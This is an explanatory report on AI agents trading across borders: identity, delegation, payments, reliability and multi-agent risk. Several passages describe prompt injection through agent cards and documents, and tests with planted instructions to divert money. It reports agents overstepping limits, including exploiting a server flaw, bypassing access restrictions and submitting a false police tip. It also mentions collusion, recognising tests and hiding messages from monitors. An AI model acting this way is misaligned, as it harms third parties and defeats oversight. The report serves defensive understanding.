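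For policy enforcement, Cui writes:

Access decision = *f*(home policy, foreign policy, task policy, context)

The formula lists its inputs but doesn't specify how to combine them. When policies conflict, the domains are supposed to disclose the relevant parts, propose changes or exceptions, agree on a merged policy for that job and all enforce it. That could work for company rules. The roaster, for example, might relax a ban on sharing its delivery schedule. But neither company can negotiate an exception to its country's data-protection law, and in Cui's example of banks working across borders, legal compliance is simply "baked into the trust parameters".

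The gateways raise a second difficulty because Cui wants them to inspect messages for compliance and sometimes transform the contents, yet also recommends end-to-end encryption. A gateway can't read messages encrypted this way, and if it changes a signed message, the signature no longer matches. He partly avoids the conflict by offering direct encrypted links between domains with high mutual trust and inspection for the rest. Companies would still have to decide who can read their orders. A central gateway is easier to manage, but all exchanges through it stop when it fails. If each company runs its own, the companies still face the original problem of establishing trust between their systems.

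Cui also sets a target of under 30 seconds for two domains previously unknown to each other to establish trust. Software could exchange certificates that fast, but the exporter's lawyers might not accept the terms.

The document is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. No IETF working group has taken it up, and the space for the group's name still holds a placeholder. Such drafts expire within six months unless someone renews them, and this one was due to expire on 15 August 2026. It gives a fairly complete list of what a cross-border connection would need, but it is not evidence that anyone has built one.

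### Taking an agent's knowledge elsewhere

Protocols between agents don't help a company that wants to replace its own agent. After a year, the roaster's agent may have detailed buying instructions, notes on suppliers and a set of skills, which are reusable written directions for particular jobs. If all this works with only one vendor's product, the roaster will have to recreate it when changing vendors.

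In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, published a joint letter called Interoperable Context. They want customers to be able to keep one knowledge base for several agents, use the same skills, plugins and instructions in any of them, and pass documents from one agent to another. They commit to adopting and extending existing standards, including MCP, and to developing new ones together where none exist.

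They also say that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one product. Privacy is a good reason to keep a supplier's chat history from other agents, but a weaker reason to stop the roaster from moving its own. A vendor that wants to keep customers has a strong incentive to say that privacy requires both. The roaster could then take its written rule "never pay before loading" to a new agent, but not what the old agent had learned from forty negotiations.

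The letter has no timetable and no test that would show whether a company had kept its promise. Anthropic and Google, which started the two main protocols, did not sign it. The letter concerns one customer moving between products, so it doesn't mention A2A. The coffee sale, however, involves two customers with opposing interests. Portable instructions would help the roaster leave a bad vendor, but they would not make its messages clearer in Nairobi.

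### When outside text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its owner's instructions and other people's text in a single stream, so it can follow a sentence in a supplier's document as if its owner had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ordinary software is less exposed because it usually keeps commands separate from data, such as the text a bank customer types into a payment reference.

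Open connection makes this much more serious, because an agent that deals with strangers has to read their text, whether it arrives in an agent card, a tool's reply, a message or a finished document. Ghumare cites two cases involving agent cards that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the wrong place. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the agent that reads them. Shared skills carry a similar risk, since a skill consists of instructions that an agent is supposed to follow.

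A2A 1.0 lets publishers sign their cards. The publisher puts the card into a standard form and signs it, and the reader checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the card after it is signed, the check fails. But as Ghumare points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key is trustworthy. A dishonest supplier can still sign a harmful card.

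Developers can also mark outside text as untrusted, train models to ignore instructions inside it, or scan for suspicious passages. These measures make a successful attack less likely but still possible, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until an attack works.

Limiting what a deceived agent can do is probably more effective. The roaster could have one agent read suppliers' documents with no access to money, and let it pass only a price, a quantity and a date to a second agent that places orders. Those fields could not carry an instruction hidden in a document. A false price could still get through, though, and the second agent would have less information about unusual offers that need explanation.

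A2A has rules along these lines for authorisation. Pausing a task to ask for permission does not grant it, and approval for one step must not be assumed to cover later ones. Passwords and similar secrets should be sent through a separate channel so that the agents in a long chain can't read them. If a human gives the approval, an agent that has been misled may show them a misleading summary, so the roaster's buyer should approve the actual quantity, price and recipient, taken directly from the order.

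## How can someone abroad check whom an agent acts for?

An exporter in Nairobi can check whom a stranger's agent acts for by asking for a chain of digitally signed statements that leads back to a company the exporter can identify. The mathematics behind these signatures is decades old and already protects most of the web. Agreeing on whose statements to trust is much harder, especially across a border.

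### Signatures and credentials

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys, both very large numbers. The roaster keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign an order, its software combines the private key with the order's text to produce a signature that fits only that text. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the roaster's private key produced the signature and that the text has not changed since. If someone changes €12,000 to €72,000 in the order, the check fails.

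At this point the exporter knows only that the holder of some key approved the order. A credential, which is a digitally signed statement about an agent or its principal, can connect the key to a name. For example, a German chamber of commerce could sign a statement that the key belongs to a particular roaster in Hamburg. The exporter needs the chamber's public key to check the signature, but it doesn't need to have dealt with the roaster before.

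The agent must also show that the credential is its own. Many systems rely on bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that organisations often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer credential specifies the agent's public key. The exporter's software sends the agent a random number to sign with the matching private key, and a thief who has copied only the credential can't produce the signature.

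### Binding, certification and IDs

Identity binding means verifying the identity of a legal person and then linking that person to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. Just as a plate doesn't display the driver's name, identity binding need not publish the roaster's. It could reveal just that a real company stands behind the agent, and disclose the rest only to a court.

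Binding gives the exporter someone to pursue if the deal goes wrong, and evidence that the agent made the deal on the roaster's behalf. It also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. Ordinary logins provide some of this protection, since a bank knows who its customers are. But two agents that meet directly have no comparable login, and many online accounts are tied only to a pseudonym.

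Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, whether a human reviews its orders and how it handles confidential data. An auditor can verify that an approval step exists, but certifying that an agent will never break a safety rule is much harder. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates create false confidence when they go beyond what the science supports.

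Certifiers can also fail to do their job. TRUSTe, an American company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research that found sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, so a careless certifier attracted them.

An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry its other credentials. It is most useful when an agent divides a job among sub-agents, because the IDs can link each sub-agent's actions to the agent that created it. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with Google" buttons, lets a user give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. But each token works for one service, and OAuth alone doesn't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

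### A trial order, link by link

Suppose the roaster wants a small trial lot before buying a full container. It authorises its buying agent to spend up to €20,000, and the buying agent gives a sub-agent part of that authority.

| Signed by | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Roaster | Buying agent | May buy green coffee for up to €20,000 in total, until 31 January 2027 |
| Buying agent | Sub-agent | May buy Kenyan arabica from this exporter for up to €12,000, until 15 January 2027 |
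| Sub-agent | Exporter | Order for 30 bags of 60 kg at €6.10 a kilo, €10,980 in total |

The exporter's software starts with a credential from an issuer it trusts, which shows that a public key belongs to the roaster. It uses that key to check the first authorisation, which contains the buying agent's public key. It then uses the buying agent's key to check the second authorisation, which contains the sub-agent's key, and uses the sub-agent's key to check the order. It also confirms that nobody has revoked either authorisation and that it has not already processed the same order.

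Each authorisation must fit inside the one above it. If the limits along a chain are *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the last agent can spend at most

min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

which here is €12,000. In the same way, the earliest expiry date applies, and the sub-agent may buy only goods that every authorisation covers.

If the sub-agent orders 36 bags for €13,176, the exporter's software rejects the order. The buying agent can fix this without asking a human by signing a new authorisation for €14,000, which is within its own limit. An order for 60 bags would cost €21,960. If the buying agent signed an authorisation for €25,000 to cover it, the signature would be genuine, but the chain would fail because the agent can't grant more authority than it has.

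A chain like this can't enforce the total budget. The buying agent could create a second sub-agent, also with a €12,000 limit, to buy from an Ethiopian exporter. If the second sub-agent spends €11,000, the two purchases come to €21,980, which is over the €20,000 budget. Each exporter sees a valid chain but can't see the other's sale. The buying agent could prevent this by setting limits that add up to no more than €20,000, but the exporters would have to trust it to do so. A payment network that deducts each purchase from one running total is more dependable.

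If the roaster discovers that someone has tampered with its buying agent, it can revoke the first authorisation, which also ends the sub-agent's authority. Revoking only the second authorisation would stop the sub-agent but leave the buying agent free to trade. The exporter also has to learn of the revocation. Its software can check a list of revoked credentials before accepting each order, but if it saves a copy of the list for a day, a revoked agent could keep buying for up to a day.

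The roaster could instead issue credentials that expire after ten minutes and renew them automatically. The exporter then wouldn't need a list, but an outage at the roaster would also stop legitimate orders. Under either method, if the exporter accepts an order at 10:01 and the roaster revokes the authority at 10:02, what happens depends on the law that governs the sale.

OAuth handles a single step from user to agent fairly easily, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, but a service at the end of a longer chain of agents often receives only the last agent's credential, without the user's original limits. Forkast's *What is agent identity* lists the information such a service would need, including who created the first agent, whether it had the right to delegate, and which permissions it passed on. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a draft specification for carrying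 this information from one service to the next, so that authority narrows as agents pass it on.

### Standards for agents at home and abroad

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how they might identify agents and how agents differ from other software. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, responded to a separate NIST request about the security of AI agents. It said that people and agents expect more detailed results from identity systems than those systems can yet deliver.

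By August NIST had firmer advice, recommending that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. People often give an agent their own password instead, so the records can't show whether the person or the agent acted. NIST also recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, because an agent with broad access may pursue its goal in unexpected ways and could delete an entire dataset in the process. Even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's principles for designing the systems that manage these identities.

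The Nairobi exporter can't rely on this project yet. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST is working on agents inside an organisation and has left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later versions. To the exporter, the roaster's agent is one of these external agents. The problem is unsolved even within one government. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

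The IETF's work on Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise the company that operates an agent, even if the two have had no earlier dealings. The agent signs each request and gives a web address where its operator publishes a public key, which the website uses to check the signature. Until now, most automated visitors have only stated their name in a line of text, which any impostor can copy. Web Bot Auth can show that a request comes from, say, OpenAI's agent, but it doesn't identify the roaster who is using that agent or show what the roaster has authorised.

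Delegation took up much of the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the groups responsible for OAuth and for identifying software that runs across several systems. They discussed how OAuth's client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference hardly mattered when every copy of a program behaved alike, but it matters a great deal if thousands of roasters use the same agent with different budgets, or if one copy creates sub-agents.

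A separate session at the meeting, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, covered how to trace authority and actions from agent to agent. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to explore a topic before deciding whether to start a working group, so a finished standard is probably some way off. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as building them.

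### Agents that don't identify themselves

All these methods depend on agents identifying themselves voluntarily. Many websites publish a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but the file cannot stop a visitor from opening them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) found that some agents ignore such rules.

One argument for ignoring robots.txt is that it was written for crawlers, which copy whole sites. Perplexity, an AI search company, said in 2025 that an agent fetching a page because a person asked for it is more like a web browser. This argument is reasonable for a single page, but less convincing for an agent that visits 500 coffee sellers every hour, even if one person asked it to.

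Anonymity may also have commercial advantages for an agent. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some websites' business. A site that can recognise such an agent can also block it or show it a higher price. To get agents to sign their requests, sites will probably have to offer benefits such as faster access or simpler ordering. Sites could instead block all unsigned traffic, but that would also shut out people whose browsers or accessibility tools look like bots.

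### Proof of consent in payments

When a person buys something online, the shop and the bank look for signs that the cardholder is present, such as a familiar device or a code sent to a phone. An agent that enters card details looks much like a thief's software. Payment companies therefore need to confirm that the agent is legitimate and that the customer agreed to this purchase. The main protocols address different parts of this problem.

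Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced with the network company Cloudflare in October 2025, mostly helps the shop recognise the agent. It builds on Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its request, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa provides for approved agents. The signature works only for that shop's website and expires within minutes, so a copy can't be used elsewhere. The agent can also indicate whether it is browsing or buying, and pass on details that let the shop recognise a returning customer.

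Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026, records what the customer agreed to. It resembles the delegation chain in the coffee order. The card issuer signs a credential for the customer's key, the customer signs the limits within which the agent may buy, and the agent signs the purchase. If the customer later disputes the payment, the bank can compare the purchase with the limits. The agent can show the order to the shop and the payment details to the card network, so the shop doesn't have to see the payment details.

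Ant International, a Singapore-based payment company, has a protocol for mobile payments. Many people in Asia pay from a wallet on their phone and have no credit card, so a system that assumes a card would exclude them.

A shop that wanted to serve all these customers' agents would have to support three systems. In September 2026 the three companies set out to connect them through a joint framework called Know Your Agent. The name echoes "know your customer", the rules that require banks to verify their clients. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the framework is meant to simplify transactions for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces, with strong safeguards. If it works, an agent that one network has checked would not have to repeat the whole process with the next, which is a practical form of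 mutual recognition between companies.

Agreement among payment companies doesn't settle whether a government will accept the same proof of identity, or who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase. It also helps only with payments that pass through their systems. A roaster would more likely pay for a container of coffee by bank transfer or letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay once it receives the shipping documents). The exporter's agent also needs authority to sell, and a check on the buyer's payment doesn't establish that authority.

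Signed consent is also less reliable when people don't read what they are approving. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this by sending login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. A roaster who sets a budget once and reviews only unusual orders may therefore have better control than one who approves every step.

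### Whose word counts abroad

The delegation chain for the coffee order begins with a credential that ties a key to the roaster. If a German chamber of commerce issued it, the exporter must decide whether to trust a chamber it may never have heard of. The roaster has the same difficulty with a Kenyan issuer.

The Legal Entity Identifier, the code that regulators promoted after the 2008 financial crisis, offers a way around this because it already works across borders. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which manages the system, has developed a digitally signed version. GLEIF authorises issuers, an issuer signs a credential for a company, and the company can sign credentials for people who act in its name. One more link in the chain would cover the company's agents. The exporter and the roaster could then check each other's credentials starting from GLEIF's key, without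 a separate agreement between their countries about issuers.

FIDO standards could make it easier to verify that a person approved an agent's authority. They are the basis of passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key that the owner keeps on a device and unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. The roaster's buyer could use a passkey to sign the €20,000 authorisation, which would be much better evidence of approval than a typed password. NIST reports that FIDO is also in the early stages of studying credentials for agents that would be bound to a user's identity. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, counts GLEIF and FIDO among several organisations trying to link an agent's identity to its authority.

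Neither system covers everyone. A cooperative of Kenyan smallholders may not have a Legal Entity Identifier, and a private customer generally can't get one. If German buyers' agents required the identifier, they would exclude some honest sellers.

A single weak issuer can also harm people in other countries. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created more than 500 false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on internet users in Iran, whose browsers accepted it because they trusted DigiNotar. Browser makers then removed the company from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The response worked because a few browser makers could act for almost everyone. No similar group exists yet for agents, so each company or payment network would have to notice a bad issuer and drop it.

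Experts from different countries do at least agree on the goal. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at Chinese and American AI companies, lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Its research priorities include systems to identify and authenticate agents. But even if Chinese and American experts both support traceable identity, their governments can still refuse to accept each other's issuers.

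### A valid identity and a bad purchase

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that runs on an existing company account with broad permissions. Within two weeks it has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Its suppliers would have seen a real company and a working account throughout. Bradshaw's remedy, which includes a named person responsible for the agent, narrower permissions and better records, would have prevented many of the bad orders, but not the ones within the agent's limits.

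The same applies to an agent that an outsider has deceived. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's document causes the sub-agent to buy stale coffee for €11,900, the sub-agent will sign the order with its own key and every check will succeed. Only the €12,000 limit protects the roaster before the order is placed. Afterwards, the roaster can use the signatures to see which agent placed the order and who authorised that agent.

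### What traceability reveals

Identity systems can expose the people they are meant to protect. Flanagan points out that requests made by agents may reveal much more than ordinary browsing does. A visit to an airline's website shows that someone may want to fly, while an instruction to an agent might also reveal their medical condition, their budget and that they are travelling to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine what they know about that person.

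Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers who stole records of agents' activity could also learn which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit, then plant hidden instructions on those sites.

Limited disclosure answers part of this objection. Flanagan observes that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. In one common method, the issuer combines each fact in a credential with a random number, calculates a short fingerprint of the result, and signs the list of fingerprints. The agent can then reveal one fact and its random number. The exporter recalculates the fingerprint and finds it on the signed list, but learns nothing about the other facts. If the agent shows the same list to several sellers, they can still use it to track the agent, so issuers may need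 to provide a version with new random numbers for each use.

In a negotiation, a roaster has reason to hide the spending limit in the delegation chain. An exporter who sees that the sub-agent may spend €12,000 on 30 bags can work out that the roaster would pay up to €6.67 a kilo, and has little reason to accept €6.10. But if the agent hides the limit, the exporter can't check that the order falls within it.

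A trusted intermediary, such as a payment network, could do that check by comparing the order with the limit and answering only yes or no. It would have to answer only for orders that the sub-agent had already signed, because otherwise an exporter could soon find the limit by testing different prices. An intermediary could also hold the roaster's identity and release it only if a dispute arose. Chan and colleagues compare this to how internet providers can share information about a customer in response to a criminal investigation.

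This protection seems more important for private individuals than for a coffee roaster, whose name will be on the shipping documents anyway. A sensible rule might require an agent buying a container of coffee to name the company it acts for, but require only proof of payment from an agent buying a book. However, intermediaries would collect a lot of sensitive information in one place, and Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request it and when. That question is especially difficult across borders, since a German intermediary would have to decide whether a Kenyan court's request justified revealing a customer's name.

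## How predictable are agents, alone and in large numbers?

The best AI models now answer easy questions correctly on almost every try. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one job, so small error rates add up. Thousands of agents may also run on the same model, so an error they share can affect a whole market on the same day.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which might change a name or the layout of a picture. At least three out of four people had solved each original with only pen and paper. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

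On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was right 69% of the time on a single try but would get all sixteen right only 19% of the time.

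If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get sixteen in a row right only 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong on nearly every try. Flash-Lite is more erratic. It would get 84% of the questions right at least once in four tries, but only 53% right all four times. A developer can find a consistent error by testing and give that job to a person or another program, but an occasional error may not appear until the agent is in use.

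It's also hard to guess which tasks will cause trouble. The people in the study did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. A roaster who judges an agent like a new employee may check the wrong things, because the agent could interpret the delivery terms correctly but miscount the bags in a warehouse photo. When one of the twelve best models made errors in a family of four similar questions, the errors were usually confined to one question, and the model solved the other three on all six tries. An agent that handles three test orders correctly may therefore still fail on a fourth that looks almost the same.

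Reliability also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. The operator can often choose this, and more reasoning costs more. Lowering the setting from high to low cut Gemini 4 Carbon's score for being right every time from 81% to 63%. On questions about arithmetic and following rules, the score fell from 98% to 55%. The other side can't see this setting, so if the exporter tested the roaster's agent in January, it wouldn't know if the roaster chose a cheaper setting in February.

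Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so a random sample of easy questions would produce fewer errors. They also tested models on answering single questions, which is simpler than an agent's work.

### Small changes in the task

Agents have to cope with tools and other people's data, so Rabanser and colleagues tested their robustness as well as their repeatability. They reworded instructions (for example, from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan"), made tools time out, reordered the fields in a database and changed the format of dates. They then divided the new success rate by the original one. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% after such a change would score 0.75.

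They found that two years of new models had raised success rates much more than reliability. The leading companies' models had similar scores, so a roaster could not solve the problem by changing supplier. The gap between success and reliability may be closing, at least on simple questions. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% for being right every time, and version 5.2 scored 74%.

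An agent can also reach the same result by a different route each time, and Rabanser and colleagues score this variation separately. The agent might check the roaster's stock before ordering in one run, then skip the check in the next and order the right amount by luck. The orders alone would not show this difference, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. It also warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

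### Gaps in the instructions

Researchers prepare the tasks in tests like these, but agents on the open web meet situations that nobody prepared. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken without its developers intending them:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
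- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and considered these actions much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

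On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it made up a sighting related to an unsolved murder and submitted it through a Philadelphia police tip form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police received the tip as spam and did not investigate it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic has since switched off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) also reports.

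Most people would know not to invent evidence about a murder without being told. The model had a list of prohibitions, and such a list covers only what its writer thought of. A roaster would do better to list what the agent may do, such as read certain sellers' pages and send orders through one channel, and to block everything else. The block has to be outside the model and quite thorough, because an agent may find another way to reach a page its tools would not open, as in the link-shortening case. These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens.

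### How errors add up over a long job

Suppose that each step of a job succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the whole job. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is

*p*^*n*

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 20 steps about 82% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 95% of the time, it could fail only about once in 1,950 steps.

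Agents often do better than this because they can fix their mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. It can therefore try something else when a step fails. If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

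Repairs depend on noticing the error, which is much easier in some kinds of work than in others. Reid and colleagues point out that software suits agents unusually well because a program can check the output and errors show up quickly. In law, only a qualified person can check the work, and in long-range planning an early error can spoil every later step. In the coffee sale, an order with a missing field comes back at once with an error message, but if the agents assume different bag sizes, nobody may notice until the container arrives.

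### Testing agents in nine languages

Most tests of AI models are in English, which limits what a Kenyan exporter or a German roaster can learn from them. A network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) has tried to fill this gap with joint tests. The first was a pilot on one model, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes calls a proof of concept in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. In February 2025, the network presented a second exercise, which compared results across languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third covered agents, and the network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

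One part of the third exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Mandarin Chinese. One agent used a large model that only its developer could run, and the other used a smaller model that anyone could download. All the tools were simulated.

Some tasks were plainly harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to complete the original task without following that instruction. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to write to someone who shared a name with another contact. The agent could pass by asking which person the user meant. Human reviewers decided whether each attempt passed.

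The large model passed 46% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language. The smaller model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Overall scores were slightly higher in English, but only because the large model did better in it, and the testers found no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

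These scores are a poor guide to how often an agent does something dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools, and agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Each agent attempted each task only once. The models are also old, since the first results date from July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

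The testers' findings about testing will probably stay useful for longer. They had two other language models judge the same attempts and compared their verdicts with the human reviewers'. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, both judges classified the request as innocent. They disagreed with the reviewers most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A company with thousands of agents will probably need AI models to monitor them, and these results suggest that the monitoring could be weakest in languages with less training data.

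Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One filled in an application with a fake identity and advised using such simulations responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are a weaker guide to real use. The Korean team varied the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words and found no significant effect on safety. A roaster therefore can't count on making an agent safer just by making it less random.

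### When agents trade with each other

In a market, each agent's best move depends on what the others do, a difficulty that single-agent tests leave out. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market to study this. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, and businesses' agents answered them. Agents could search, send messages, check for new ones, propose orders and pay. At the start, the customer's agent did not know which businesses could fill the order or at what price, and the businesses' agents did not know the customer's budget.

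With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. A coffee exporter that took an hour to check its stock would lose the sale to one that offered worse beans immediately, so other exporters' agents would have to answer before they had checked. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may favour the first offer less. A roaster could also tell its agent to collect offers until noon and compare them all.

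Sellers' agents can cause a different problem. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Nobody told the models to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. A regulator who inspected one of these agents would find a program designed to make a profit, as any seller would want.

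*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this kind of failure collusion, in which agents cooperate in a way that harms others. The report distinguishes it from miscoordination, in which agents that want the same thing fail to achieve it, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In the coffee trade, miscoordination might mean that each agent expects the other to book the ship. In a conflict, both might hold out for a better price until the coffee goes stale, even though both would have accepted either price. These failures need different remedies. Clearer messages would get the ship booked, but they would not end the stand-off over price and might make collusion easier.

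### Who can correct a failure

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the rules that all the agents can be relied on to share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example in the coffee trade | What the roaster can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation that runs every agent | The roaster's buying agent and its sub-agent | Inspect, change or stop either agent |
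| Federated governance | Several organisations that have agreed on common rules | Buyers' and sellers' agents on one trading platform | Stop its own agent and ask the platform to act against others |
| Open environment | No central authority | An unknown agent that contacts the roaster over the internet | Limit its own losses or refuse to deal |

The risks accumulate from one tier to the next. Even if a roaster runs both agents, it has to worry about bad instructions and excessive permissions. On a shared platform, it also has to consider that the other companies' interests differ from its own. On the open internet, failures can also involve whole populations of agents. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that hide messages from human monitors, generate approval requests faster than people can review them, or copy themselves and take over shared infrastructure. They include some of these failures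 because the consequences would be serious, although there is less evidence for them than for ordinary mistakes.

The framework is most useful for showing where a company's own precautions stop working. But it leaves out cases where the person behind an agent breaks the agreed rules, which may be the bigger worry in a sale between strangers. For example, an exporter could ship the wrong coffee even though its agent behaved exactly as designed.

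### When many agents fail together

Companies often insure against rare, unrelated mishaps because their total is easy to predict. How predictable the total is for agents depends on how closely their failures are connected.

Suppose that each of *N* agents fails on a given day with probability *q*, and that the correlation between any two agents' failures is *r*. If *r* is 0, one agent's failure says nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, they all fail or all succeed together. The variance of a single agent's outcome is *q*(1 − *q*), and the formula that Ross and colleagues applied to trading errors then gives the variance of the share that fails:

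*q*(1 − *q*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of this, describes how far the share typically strays from its average. With 10,000 agents and a failure rate of 1%, an average of 100 agents fail each day whatever the correlation is. The spread around that average changes enormously:

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of the failing share | Number of independent agents with the same spread |
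|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 percentage points | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 percentage points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 percentage points | 2 |

At *r* = 0, between 70 and 130 of the 10,000 agents fail on almost any given day, so a payment network could plan for the failures. At *r* = 0.1, the share that fails varies as much from day to day as it would with only ten independent agents.

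The correlation between agents' failures doesn't show how bad the worst day could be. Among 10,000 agents, it would be about 0.1 if none failed on ten days out of eleven and 1,100 failed on the eleventh. It would also be about 0.1 if some 90 failed on a normal day and all 10,000 failed together once in a thousand days. A market could probably keep working under the first pattern. Someone who watched the second for a year would most likely see nothing unusual and conclude that the agents failed almost independently.

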